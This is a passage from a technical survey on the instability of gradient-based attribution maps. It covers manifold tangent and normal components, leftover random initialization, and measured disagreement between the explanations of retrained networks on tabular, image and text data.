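Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a network's gradient is tangent to the data manifold. To know the manifold exactly, they generated digit images from a model with a 10-number code, so d was 10 and D was 1,024. A random vector's tangent part would have about 0.1 of the vector's length. For a normally trained network with over 99% accuracy, the gradient's tangent part had on average 0.31 of the gradient's length. This is clearly better than chance, but the normal part still made up about 90% of the gradient's squared length. *Generative Model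 Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also reports consistently weak alignment between tangent directions and the loss gradients of normally trained models.

Bordt and colleagues propose that attribution maps are more structured and explanatory the closer they are to the tangent directions. In a user study, they showed people the tangent and normal parts of maps side by side and asked which was more structured. People chose the tangent part 580 times out of 600 and never chose the normal part. The preference was weaker for pairs of complete maps, whose tangent fractions averaged 0.38 and 0.32. People chose the map with the higher fraction 315 times and the other 143 times.

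These results are about how the maps look. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random tangent vector also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the model, so they regard alignment with the tangent space as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. They also prove that high accuracy does not guarantee alignment. They construct a problem in which a classifier makes no test errors, but for almost half of the inputs its gradient is perpendicular to the data manifold, so the projected map would be blank.

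Recent work on language models suggests that the normal part can be useful. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) studied the J-lens, a tool for finding which words a model's internal state tends to lead to. It takes the derivatives of the last layer with respect to an earlier layer and averages them over many texts. They proved a version of the extension theorem for it. Under mild conditions, changing a model's behaviour off the manifold of internal states can change the readout arbitrarily without affecting the outputs on the manifold.

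However, when Mackey and colleagues kept only the tangent part of each derivative, the readouts became much worse in the three language models they tested. One reason is that, in the middle and late layers, the tangent parts from different texts largely cancelled out when averaged. They believe the normal part reflects how training shaped the model, even though the outputs on the data don't determine it. This evidence is about averages over many texts, so it doesn't show that the normal part of any single map is informative. But it does mean we can't dismiss the normal part as noise just because the data don't determine it.

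### A finite sample fixes even less

The guarantees about tangent parts all assume that two models agree at every point on the manifold, but in practice people can compare them at only a finite number of points. Agreement at separate points does not fix the slopes there, in tangent or normal directions, as with the sine wave that is zero at every whole number.

We can rule out such waves by assuming that models change slowly between data points, but the points may be far apart. If MNIST's 60,000 training images were spread evenly over a 13-dimensional cube, neighbouring images would be about 0.43 of the cube's width apart. Reducing this to a tenth would take about ten trillion images. Two retrained networks can therefore have different projected maps even if they agree on every image in the data set and the estimated tangent directions are perfect.

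### Words are isolated points

Text is a more extreme case. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding, taken from a fixed table. GPT-2's table has about 50,000 tokens with 768 numbers each. Every text is a sequence of entries from this table, so the possible inputs are isolated points. Isolated points form a manifold of dimension zero, which has no tangent directions. Two models could therefore give the same output for every possible text and still have completely different gradients with respect to the embeddings. The nonlinear loan model shows how this can happen, if we treat the gender values 1 and −1 as the embeddings of two words.

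Nobody can move a word slightly in the direction of its gradient, so people usually score a word by the gradient's length, as *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) notes. But a model's outputs on all possible texts don't determine this length either.

One way to try to recover some tangent directions is to treat the embeddings as samples from an underlying smooth surface, but there may be no single surface to project onto. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested for such a surface in GPT-2 and three larger models. On a smooth surface without sharp bends, the number of tokens within a given distance of a token should grow at a steady rate that depends on the surface's dimension. They found statistically significant departures from this pattern in all four models.

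Methods that use the space between words face the same difficulty. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, note that the straight line from a word to a baseline can pass far from any real word, where the model was not trained. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) raises the same concern. Sanyal and Ren tried paths that stay closer to real words, and their explanations scored better than those of existing gradient methods in eight of nine settings.

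Trained models often behave sensibly on inputs between words, even though no text determines how they behave there. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models blends of two words' embeddings and recorded the probability of answering "yes" or "no". In about 20% of cases, this probability fell outside the range between its values for the two original words by more than 0.05, although one would expect it to stay within that range.

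## Why do two training runs settle on different gradients?

Models with conflicting gradients can be built by hand, but ordinary training also produces them. The duplicated-feature model is simple enough for us to follow every step.

### Gradient descent on two copies of a feature

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a small step against the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For the duplicated-feature model w1·x1 + w2·x2, the loss is A·(w1 + w2 − 1)², where A is the average of x1². The derivative with respect to either weight is 2A·(w1 + w2 − 1), so every step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum w1 + w2 moves towards 1, but the difference w1 − w2 stays at its random starting value.

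Suppose A is 1 and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.1. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.2) moves to (0.48, −0.02), then to (0.588, 0.088), and ends at (0.75, 0.25). A run that starts at (−0.4, 0.4) ends at (0.1, 0.9). The two models give identical predictions on every row, but they rank the features in opposite orders. If both starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, two runs will produce opposite rankings half the time. Training for longer doesn't change the ranking because the loss doesn't depend on the difference between the two weights.

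The same thing happens in any linear model trained by plain gradient descent. Each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input vector, so any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the data never changes. He, Tsai and Ward (2022) derive this for linear regression in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, showing that the trained model's slope in a normal direction equals its starting weight in that direction. Anders and colleagues proved that agreement on the data does not constrain the normal part of the gradient, and here the random starting weights determine that part.

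Starting a linear model at (0, 0) would give (0.5, 0.5) every time, but neural networks need random starts because neurons that start with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical. Changing the optimiser doesn't solve the problem either. If tax is always 0.4 times income, Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, moves both weights by about the same amount instead of in the ratio 1 to 0.4. This changes the normal part, but for reasons unrelated to whether income or tax matters.

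### Weight decay removes the difference slowly

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, here (λ/2)·(w1² + w2²), where λ sets its strength. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. The rest of the loss doesn't affect the difference w1 − w2, so weight decay shrinks it to zero. With λ = 0.01, both runs end at about (0.499, 0.499), and a smaller λ brings the result closer to (0.5, 0.5). Among the perfectly fitting models, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squared weights, and it is also the tangent part that they all share.

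However, this takes much longer than fitting the data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sum of the weights comes within 0.01 of its final value after about ten steps, while the difference between them takes about 700 steps to halve. If training stops when the loss levels off, almost all of the initial difference remains.

Real features are more often near copies of each other than exact copies. If the data vary slightly in a normal direction, they determine the weight in that direction, but He et al. show that gradient descent needs time proportional to 1/σ² to find it, where σ is the standard deviation of that variation. Learning is therefore 10,000 times slower when σ is 0.01 than when it is 1. The resulting weight may not be meaningful, because unless the target is exactly linear, chance correlations among N examples can give it a size of roughly 1/(σ√N), which is 1 when σ is 0.01 and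 N is 10,000.

### How far this carries over to neural networks

Each neuron in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the input features, so each training example changes that neuron's weights by a multiple of the input. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. He and colleagues prove this for networks of any depth with ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. Training still changes the later layers, which control how strongly this perpendicular part affects the output. In deep networks without ReLUs, training can make the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace larger or smaller than it was at the start.

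Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate how large the leftover part is. They wanted to explain why tiny changes to an input can flip a network's answer. Their network has two layers, and training changes only the first. The data span d of the D input dimensions, and k of the m neurons are active for the input in question. With standard starting weights and no weight decay, the length of the gradient's normal part almost certainly lies between these bounds when there are many normal directions:

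√(k(D − d) / (2mD)) and √(2k(D − d) / (mD))

For images with 784 pixels, data that span 32 dimensions and half the neurons active, the normal part has a length between 0.49 and 0.98. Each run draws the surviving weights independently at random, so the normal parts from two runs point in unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 if they matched, is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. The theorem doesn't give the length of the tangent part, so we can't use it to work out how much of the whole map is noise.

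Weight decay shrinks the upper bound at every step by the same fraction as in the linear example. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the bound falls by about 39% after 10,000 steps and 99% after 100,000.

Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When they made the first layer's starting weights smaller, flipping a label took a larger change in the normal directions, but almost the same change as before in the tangent directions. We should expect this if the normal part of the gradient comes from the starting weights.

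The main limitation is the assumption that the data lie in a flat subspace. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image can be tangent at another, so training may update all of the weights. The points on a circle, for example, span the whole plane. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case open. Their measurements suggest that image data fall somewhere between lying in a flat subspace and spanning the whole space. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 possible directions hold 90% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 do. The data vary only a little in many of the remaining directions, and learning is slow in those directions.

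In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) measured how much of the random start survives training, without assuming a flat subspace. They trained a network with 4,810 parameters on small images of digits and computed how its final parameters depended on the initial ones. In about 3,000 directions in parameter space, a change to the start passed through training almost unaltered. Changing the trained network in these directions had virtually no effect on its test predictions, but it affected predictions on images of random static about as much as changes in other directions did. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an input, and static is much further from the data than that, so this is only indirect evidence about attribution maps.

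Training can also reduce how much of the gradient comes from the random initialization. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that a network's response to internal activations unlike those it saw in training depends on its random initial structure. But in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the derivatives increasingly lined up with the directions in which the activations varied.

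### Learning different features

Networks can also differ in what they learn. Most photographs of cars show both wheels and headlights, and either is enough to recognise a car. If one network learns to detect wheels and another learns to detect headlights, their gradient maps will differ even if no noise remains from the start of training.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of this problem. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data, even when the architecture and training data are fixed. One of its examples closely resembles the duplicated feature. Early in an epidemic, the growth in infections depends only on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Different starting values therefore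 led gradient descent to different pairs of rates, which fitted the early data equally well but gave predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The larger spread on pixelated images shows that the networks were different functions. It doesn't show that they had learned different features, because leftover noise can also change a network's outputs on unusual inputs.

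Their experiment with BERT, a language model, is more informative because it used ordinary sentences. They made 100 versions with different seeds and trained them to rate how similar two sentences are. Test scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

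Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain how a network's random initial weights can decide which feature it learns. In their simplest example, each class has two features. Both appear clearly in 80% of the images, and each appears without the other in 10%.

1. The network quickly learns one of the two features, each with probability 0.5 depending on the starting weights.
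2. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Once the network is confident about these images, they have almost no further effect on the weights.
3. The network memorises the remaining 10% from incidental noise in the images. There are too few of them for it to learn the other feature.

The network reaches 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones, whichever feature it learned. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks. They also showed heat maps from ten retrained networks that highlighted different parts of the same cars, but only as an illustration.

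They also measured redundancy by training new networks on only an eighth of the output channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 81.2% to 80.1% for a wide network and from 76.1% to 70.8% for a narrower one. Many different subsets of features were therefore nearly sufficient, at least in the wide network.

### Why weight decay and more training may not help

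In a linear model with weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so every run that trains for long enough reaches it. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and a small change to the duplicated-feature model shows why this matters. Suppose the model computes a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2, which gives each feature its own two-layer path. The gradient is then (a1·b1, a2·b2).

If a1 and b1 start at 0.02 and a2 and b2 at 0.01, the initial gradient is (0.0004, 0.0001). The derivative of the loss with respect to a1 is proportional to b1, and vice versa, so the stronger path grows faster. Every step multiplies all four weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the two gradient entries stays at 4 to 1 and training ends at (0.8, 0.2). With the starting values swapped, it ends at (0.2, 0.8).

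Weight decay also shrinks all four weights by the same fraction, so it leaves the ratio unchanged however long training continues. Making all the starting weights ten times smaller does not remove the imbalance either. The difference between the gradient entries grows from 0.0003 to 0.6, which is too large to be noise left over from the start. This result depends on the features having separate paths. If both fed into the same neurons, weight decay could still lead to an even split.

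More training also has little effect once a network is confident. If the wheels alone bring the probability of "car" to 99.99%, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the "car" logit is 5,000 times smaller than it was at 50%, so the network learns very little about headlights. Weight decay can even shrink the headlight weights faster than the loss builds them up.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, found a similar pattern in small language models. Their artificial documents state an old value for some fact several times and then give a new value once. The new value is the correct answer, so a model can answer every training question by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest one. Liao and Liang trained 75 models with weight decay, three for each of 25 settings, and all reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

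To tell the two rules apart, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value several times. The new value was still the most recent, but the old one was now the rarest. In one setting, this edit shifted the three models towards the old value in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. The share differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds in 13 of the 25 settings, and the widest gaps did not narrow with further training. The test shows that models with almost perfect accuracy can respond to the same change in opposite ways. It can't prove that a model follows exactly one of the two rules, and it doesn't measure gradients.

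It can be hard to tell from a map alone whether a difference comes from leftover noise or from different learned features. If two features always appear together in the data, which one a model uses also affects the normal part of its gradient. Retraining with smaller starting weights, or with weight decay for much longer, is a better test because it should make leftover noise fade but may leave differences in learned features.

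In the linear model without weight decay, changing the order of the training examples leaves the leftover part exactly the same, but in a neural network the order can affect which feature gets ahead early on. *Sometimes I am a Tree*, a 2024 study of language models, cites earlier work that found starting weights and data order equally important for differences in performance on new data. Apicella and colleagues varied starting weights, data order and dropout separately, and found that starting weights generally caused the most disagreement between attribution maps on tabular data, with less pronounced differences on images.

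## How much do the maps of retrained networks disagree in practice?

Researchers who train the same network many times and compare the copies' maps for the same inputs report agreement ranging from very high to no better than chance. The range is due partly to differences in the networks and data, and partly to how each study scores agreement.

### Scoring two maps

Suppose two networks give these maps for an input with six features:

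| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 5 | −4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Network B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The most common measure is top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scored features that two maps have in common. If we ignore signs and set k to 3, network A's top features are 1, 2 and 3 and network B's are 1, 2 and 4, so the overlap is 2/3. A stricter version, sign agreement, counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both maps. Feature 2 lowers the output in network A and raises it in network B, so the sign agreement is 1/3.

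Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps order all the features. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The two maps here can look fairly similar or unrelated, depending on whether the ranking takes signs into account. The correlation is 0.66 if we rank the features by absolute size, and −0.14 if we rank them from most positive to most negative.

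The Euclidean distance between the two maps, which is the straight-line distance between their lists of scores, is 9.6. Unlike the other measures, it depends on the scale of the maps. Doubling every score in network B's map would raise the distance to 15.5 and leave the overlaps and rank correlations unchanged.

Measures that compare image maps one pixel at a time can give low scores to maps that people would find similar. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the right, the top-k overlap can fall to zero even though the maps look almost the same. Some studies therefore also use structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows.

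### What counts as low agreement?

Even unrelated maps share some top features by chance. If we choose two top-k sets at random from D features, each member of the first set has a k/D chance of being in the second, so the sets share a fraction k/D of their members on average. In the example this is 3/6, or 0.5. The overlap of 2/3 is weak evidence of agreement, because two random sets would overlap at least that much half the time.

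This calculation assumes that every feature is equally likely to rank among the top features, which is rarely true. Income may matter a lot to a lending model for almost every applicant, and the corners of a photograph may hardly ever matter to an image classifier. A second baseline accounts for this by comparing the maps that one network gives for different inputs. If one network's maps for two unrelated applicants share three of their top five features, then the same overlap between two networks' maps for one applicant shows only that both networks use roughly the same features in general.

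Agreement between networks can also fall below this second baseline, which means that the map depends more on which network we trained than on which input we are explaining. For example, a linear model gives every input the same map, so its baseline is 1, and almost any other linear model will agree with it less than that.

### An early benchmark

Black and colleagues, who also proved that models predicting the same labels can have almost any gradients, measured both quantities on seven data sets. They trained 500 networks for each tabular data set and 200 for each image data set, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then repeated this, removing one training example instead of changing the seed. For each tabular data set, they compared 276 pairs of networks on every test input, using plain gradients and the top five features.

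| Data set | Chance (5/D) | Same network, different inputs | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

On German Credit, where the networks rate borrowers, two networks' maps for the same person shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features, compared with 1.0 for one network's maps of two different people. On Adult, where the networks predict from census records whether someone earns over $50,000, two networks' maps shared more than four of the five. On Seizure, where the networks detect epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity, the overlap was slightly below the second baseline.

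Relative to the second baseline, retrained networks agreed about as well on Taiwanese Credit as on a set of patients taking the drug warfarin. The overlap was 0.76 on Taiwanese Credit, and Black and colleagues found 0.67 on the warfarin set. The baseline was also higher for Taiwanese Credit, at 0.55 compared with 0.37, so in both cases the overlap was a little under half of the way from the baseline to perfect agreement.

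Removing one training example changed the maps less than changing the seed did. But on German Credit, which has only 1,000 rows, networks whose training sets differed by one example shared only about half of their top five features.

Black and colleagues included inputs on which two networks made different predictions, which could exaggerate how much the explanations differ. On German Credit, 57% of the test inputs received different predictions from at least one pair of networks. If the overlap were zero on all of those inputs, the average over the rest would be 0.63, so conflicting predictions might explain much of the low average. On Seizure, networks disagreed on only 6% of the inputs. Excluding these could raise the average overlap from 0.12 to 0.13 at most, so the networks highlighted different features even when they made the same predictions.

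### The choice of measure can change the verdict

In Black and colleagues' measurements on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, networks trained from different seeds agreed on a few of the most important pixels far more often than chance, but their whole maps were no more alike than one network's maps for different pictures. The top-5 overlap between seeds was 0.26, about 40 times the chance level. The structural similarity between seeds was 0.25, half that between pictures. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, was 0.61 both between seeds and between pictures.

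Müller and colleagues compared several measures of disagreement between retrained networks. They trained networks on three tables of data, and also trained 20 recurrent networks to sort news texts by topic. They used five attribution methods and scored each pair of networks by top-k overlap, sign agreement, and Euclidean distance with and without signs. They set k to about a quarter of the features, so the overlap expected by chance was about 0.25. In most cases the overlap measures and the distances differed greatly in how much disagreement they showed. Which of the two showed more disagreement depended on the data set and the attribution method.

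For gradient methods on the simpler tables, the distances were small and varied little, while the overlap measures still showed large differences. The scale of the gradients probably explains part of this. Müller and colleagues differentiated the probabilities, whose gradients shrink towards zero when a network is confident. Suppose two networks both give an answer a probability of 99%, and their log-odds gradients have length 1 but are perpendicular. Multiplying each gradient by 0.99 × 0.01 gives the probability gradients, which are still perpendicular but only 0.014 apart.

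Requiring the networks' shared top features to have matching signs clearly increased the measured disagreement for news texts and for a table of dry beans. It made almost no difference for breast tumours and radar signals, where a feature that ranked among the most important in two networks nearly always had the same sign in both.

Some attribution methods, such as SmoothGrad, rely on random sampling, so they can give different maps for the same network and input. Before comparing networks, Müller and colleagues computed such maps ten times for each input and increased the number of samples until the results stabilized. The number required varied between networks trained on the same data, by up to a factor of three for SmoothGrad. Researchers who skip this step can mistake sampling noise for disagreement between networks. Plain gradients don't have this problem, because computing one twice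 gives the same answer.

Retraining can also change which methods disagree. For each network, Müller and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least similar. When they measured similarity by top-k overlap, the average rank correlation between two networks' lists was about 0.65, with wide variation. This average excludes correlations that were not statistically significant, so typical agreement was probably lower. Agreement between two methods on one network is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on a retrained copy.

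### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Changing the seed usually changes a network's starting weights, the order of its training data, and which neurons dropout switches off at each training step to discourage overfitting. To separate these effects, Apicella and colleagues trained three pools of 100 networks each, varying only one source of randomness in each pool. In a fourth pool, all three varied together, as they do in ordinary training.

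They repeated this for five data sets and four batch sizes (the number of examples used in each update), for a total of 8,000 networks. Three data sets were tables, with 617 acoustic measurements for each spoken letter, 64 measurements for each handwritten digit, and 21 for each artificial waveform. The other two were Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each pool, they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best. They compared two maps only when both networks predicted the same class, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier benchmark, although the networks can still give that class different probabilities.

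They made the maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records the change in output) and layer-wise relevance propagation, then measured the overlap of the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. They plotted the overlaps without listing the values, and their conclusions were about which source of randomness matters more, not how much the maps typically agree.

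In the tables, overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied, alone or together with the other two sources. This pattern held across batch sizes, thresholds and all four methods, with occasional exceptions where two sources were nearly tied. It also fits the account of how linear models train.

The sources of randomness differed much less on images. Apicella and colleagues note that they can't say why, because the type of data, the number of features and the architecture all changed together. They used simple fully connected networks for every tabular dataset and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, for both image datasets.

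Two random top-10% sets share 10% of their members on average, regardless of the number of features. This rules out one explanation they suggest, that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than on a table where it contains only a handful. The number of features affects only how much the overlap varies around 10%. With the 21 waveform features, the top 10% is two features, and two random pairs have nothing in common about 81% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the random overlap nearly always lies between 5% and 15%.

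The training settings also differed, and this could matter more. The learning rate was 0.001 for the tabular data and 0.1 for the images, with the same weight decay of 0.0001. Both used momentum, which carries 90% of each update into the next and so makes each update's total effect ten times larger. If the learning rates stayed constant, weight decay would cause less than 2% shrinkage in a weight that the data never affect over a full run on the spoken letters with the smallest batch size. Over a full CIFAR-10 run, the weight would shrink to less than a millionth of its starting value. Traces of the random initial weights could therefore remain in the tabular networks but disappear from the image networks, even if the type of data made no difference.

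### Having more good models does not mean more disagreement

Apicella and colleagues found that maps did not consistently conflict more when more models fit the data about equally well. On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally left the fewest networks within the accuracy tolerance but produced the least similar maps. Varying the data order generally left the most networks within the tolerance, and their maps were more alike.

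This can happen because the size of such a set doesn't measure how much its models differ. A hundred near-copies of one network would all fall within the tolerance and have almost identical maps. A pool with a wider spread of accuracies has fewer members close to the best one, but they can work in very different ways. On the spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points when the starting weights varied and about 1 point when only the data order or dropout varied.

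On images, the overlap between maps barely changed when Apicella and colleagues loosened the accuracy tolerance. Requiring more closely matched accuracy therefore doesn't make the maps more similar, at least in the range they tested.

Disagreement about predictions followed yet another pattern. On CIFAR-10, at least two of the qualifying networks chose different classes for up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, this share was typically below 20%. The share grows with the number of networks in the pool, because an image counts even if only one network differs from the rest. The CIFAR-10 result therefore doesn't mean that any given pair of networks disagreed on half of the images.

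### Can we tell which network a map came from?

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only the seed, the order of the data or the dropout setting. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which network in a pair had produced a given set of attribution scores. If both networks' outputs had the same explanations, the classifier could do no better than guess.

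The classifier could separate the networks well for every architecture tested. The experiments mainly used SHAP, a method that divides the output among the features. Integrated gradients was even less consistent than SHAP. The networks' final layers were very similar but a middle layer differed substantially, as one would expect of networks that reach the same answers in different ways.

They also tried support vector machines, classifiers whose standard training problem has a single best solution. From these results and checks of explanation quality, they conclude that the inconsistency comes from deep networks and not necessarily from the explanation methods.

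This test is good at detecting a difference but is a poor measure of its size. If one network's scores were all 20% larger than the other's, a classifier might learn to tell the networks apart even though their maps ranked every pixel in the same order. High separability therefore shows that retrained networks have recognisably different maps, but not that the maps highlight different parts of the image.

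### Text models and transformers

There is less evidence on language models. Besides the recurrent networks that Müller and colleagues trained on news texts, there is *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), in which Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained language models with different random seeds to classify news articles. The models were about equally accurate, but their explanations for the same text could differ substantially.

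*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) also varies the seed, but it examines patch decoding, a method that doesn't use gradients. Patch decoding applies an image transformer's final classifier to the network's internal representation of each small patch of an image. People usually expect the patches covering an object to score highest for that object's class. In small transformers trained on the same task and artificial images, some seeds produced this pattern, while others produced higher scores for the background.

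They also proved that a toy transformer can show either pattern while producing exactly the same logits. Networks with the same logits have the same gradient maps, but patch decoding can still differ between them because it reads their internal states. So we can't use these results to estimate how often the gradient maps of retrained transformers conflict.

### When is the disagreement large?

The amount of training data probably affects how much the maps disagree. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues that found explanations tend to become more stable as the training set grows. Black and colleagues' results fit this only loosely. German Credit had 700 training rows and an overlap of 0.27, while Adult had about 15,000 rows and an overlap of 0.83. But Seizure had almost 8,000 rows and the lowest overlap of any dataset.

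Two other differences might explain this. The networks for Seizure and German Credit had three hidden layers, while those for the other tables had one or two. Seizure's features are also 178 successive readings from one recording. Neighbouring readings are probably nearly the same, so a network could use either with little effect on its predictions.

Related features don't always cause large disagreement, however. Black and colleagues gave each category of an attribute, such as each occupation, its own column, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 if not, so the columns for one attribute always add up to 1. In a linear model, we can therefore add the same amount to all of their weights and subtract it from the constant term without changing any prediction. The Adult dataset has many such columns, yet the maps of networks trained on it agreed well.

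In an extreme case, Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, studied heat stress in corals using 90,579 molecular measurements for each of just 13 samples. A separate network processed each of four kinds of measurement, and a final network combined their outputs to predict whether the coral came from a heated tank. Victor then used gradients to select the 1,300 measurements that seemed to matter most.

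Victor measured how consistent these choices were on an index from 0 (random selection) to 1 (identical selection). Between seeds, the index ranged from 0.00 to 0.06. When the seed stayed the same and the training samples changed, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.30. The chosen measurements therefore depended more on the random seed than on which corals were in the training samples. A standard statistical test doesn't use a seed, so its choices were the same for every seed. When the training samples changed, its index ranged from 0.52 to 0.73.

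The classifier's accuracy did not reveal this. It scored 0.93 with the measurements chosen by gradients and 0.94 with the same number chosen at random, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who saw only the first score could easily have mistaken the gradient-chosen measurements for biological markers of heat stress. Victor now withdraws the biological conclusions that an earlier version of the study drew from the gradient scores.

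Victor's result is a poor guide to fully trained networks, because Victor computed the gradients after only 20 training steps and notes that the weights had moved little from their starting values. The gradients also described the networks' intermediate outputs, not the prediction. The result does show what happens when training has barely changed the random starting weights.

Retrained networks seem to produce more similar maps when they share most of their starting weights. For images of colorectal tissue, Black and colleagues started every run from a network already trained on ImageNet. The structural similarity between the retrained networks' maps was 0.82, compared with 0.18 between one network's maps of different images. For their Fashion-MNIST networks, which were trained from scratch, the similarity between retrained networks' maps was only 0.25. The two experiments also used different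 images and architectures, so the shared starting weights may not explain the whole difference.

Coarse summaries of many maps can be stable too. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that recognises blond hair relied on signs of a person's gender. They divided each Grad-CAM map into blocks, ranked the blocks by average score and took each block's median rank over 1,000 photographs. They then correlated the resulting profile with that of a network trained to recognise gender. The correlation stayed much the same when they retrained the networks with different seeds.

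They argue that blocks smooth out noise in individual pixels and that ranks remove differences in scale. But a stable correlation between two averaged profiles does not show that retrained networks agree about any single photograph. These networks also started from ImageNet weights, so they had much in common before training began.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't guarantee stability either. In a linear model, the part of the gradient left over from the random initialization is the same for every input, so averaging can't remove it. Victor's scores, averaged over all the training samples, still agreed no better than chance between seeds.

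## Do integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM avoid the problem?

Models whose predictions agree can have different gradients because of a term shared by all the logits, a ripple too small to notice in the outputs, or different behaviour in directions where there are no data. Instead of showing the raw gradient, most popular gradient methods average it over several inputs, multiply it by the input, or compute it at a later layer. Some of these steps remove differences between models, but methods that use the network's internal layers also introduce a new source of difference.

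### Integrated gradients fixes only the total

Integrated gradients gives feature i the score

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the way from x′ to x. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that still works where the output has levelled off. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, but its average slope on the way from 0 is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

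This is an example of completeness, the property that the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, people approximate the integral by averaging 20 to 300 gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to this difference, and using more steps if they don't.

Because of completeness, integrated gradients can detect effects that the gradient misses. In the nonlinear loan model, the slope for gender was zero for every applicant, although being a man raised the score by 1.8. If we explain a man's score using a woman as the baseline, integrated gradients gives gender the full 1.8.

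However, completeness doesn't determine how the total is split between the features. In the duplicated-feature example, the gradient is (w1, w2) everywhere, so with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the scores are also (w1, w2). The three perfectly fitting models get (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4), the same as with plain gradients, and each pair adds up to 1.

Every point on this path has x1 = x2, so the whole path lies on the data manifold and unrealistic inputs can't explain the conflict. Moving along the path raises both features equally, so the normal part of the gradient (5, −4) adds 4.5 to x1's score and subtracts 4.5 from x2's. These changes cancel in the total but still alter the individual scores. A reader of Srinivas's post asked whether a fixed reference point solves the multiplicity problem, and this example shows that it doesn't. Taking a different path doesn't help either, because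 a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere.

If the baseline is unrealistic, the scores may not even add up to the same total for each model. With the baseline (1, 0), which cannot occur in these data, the totals for the three models are 0, 1 and −4.

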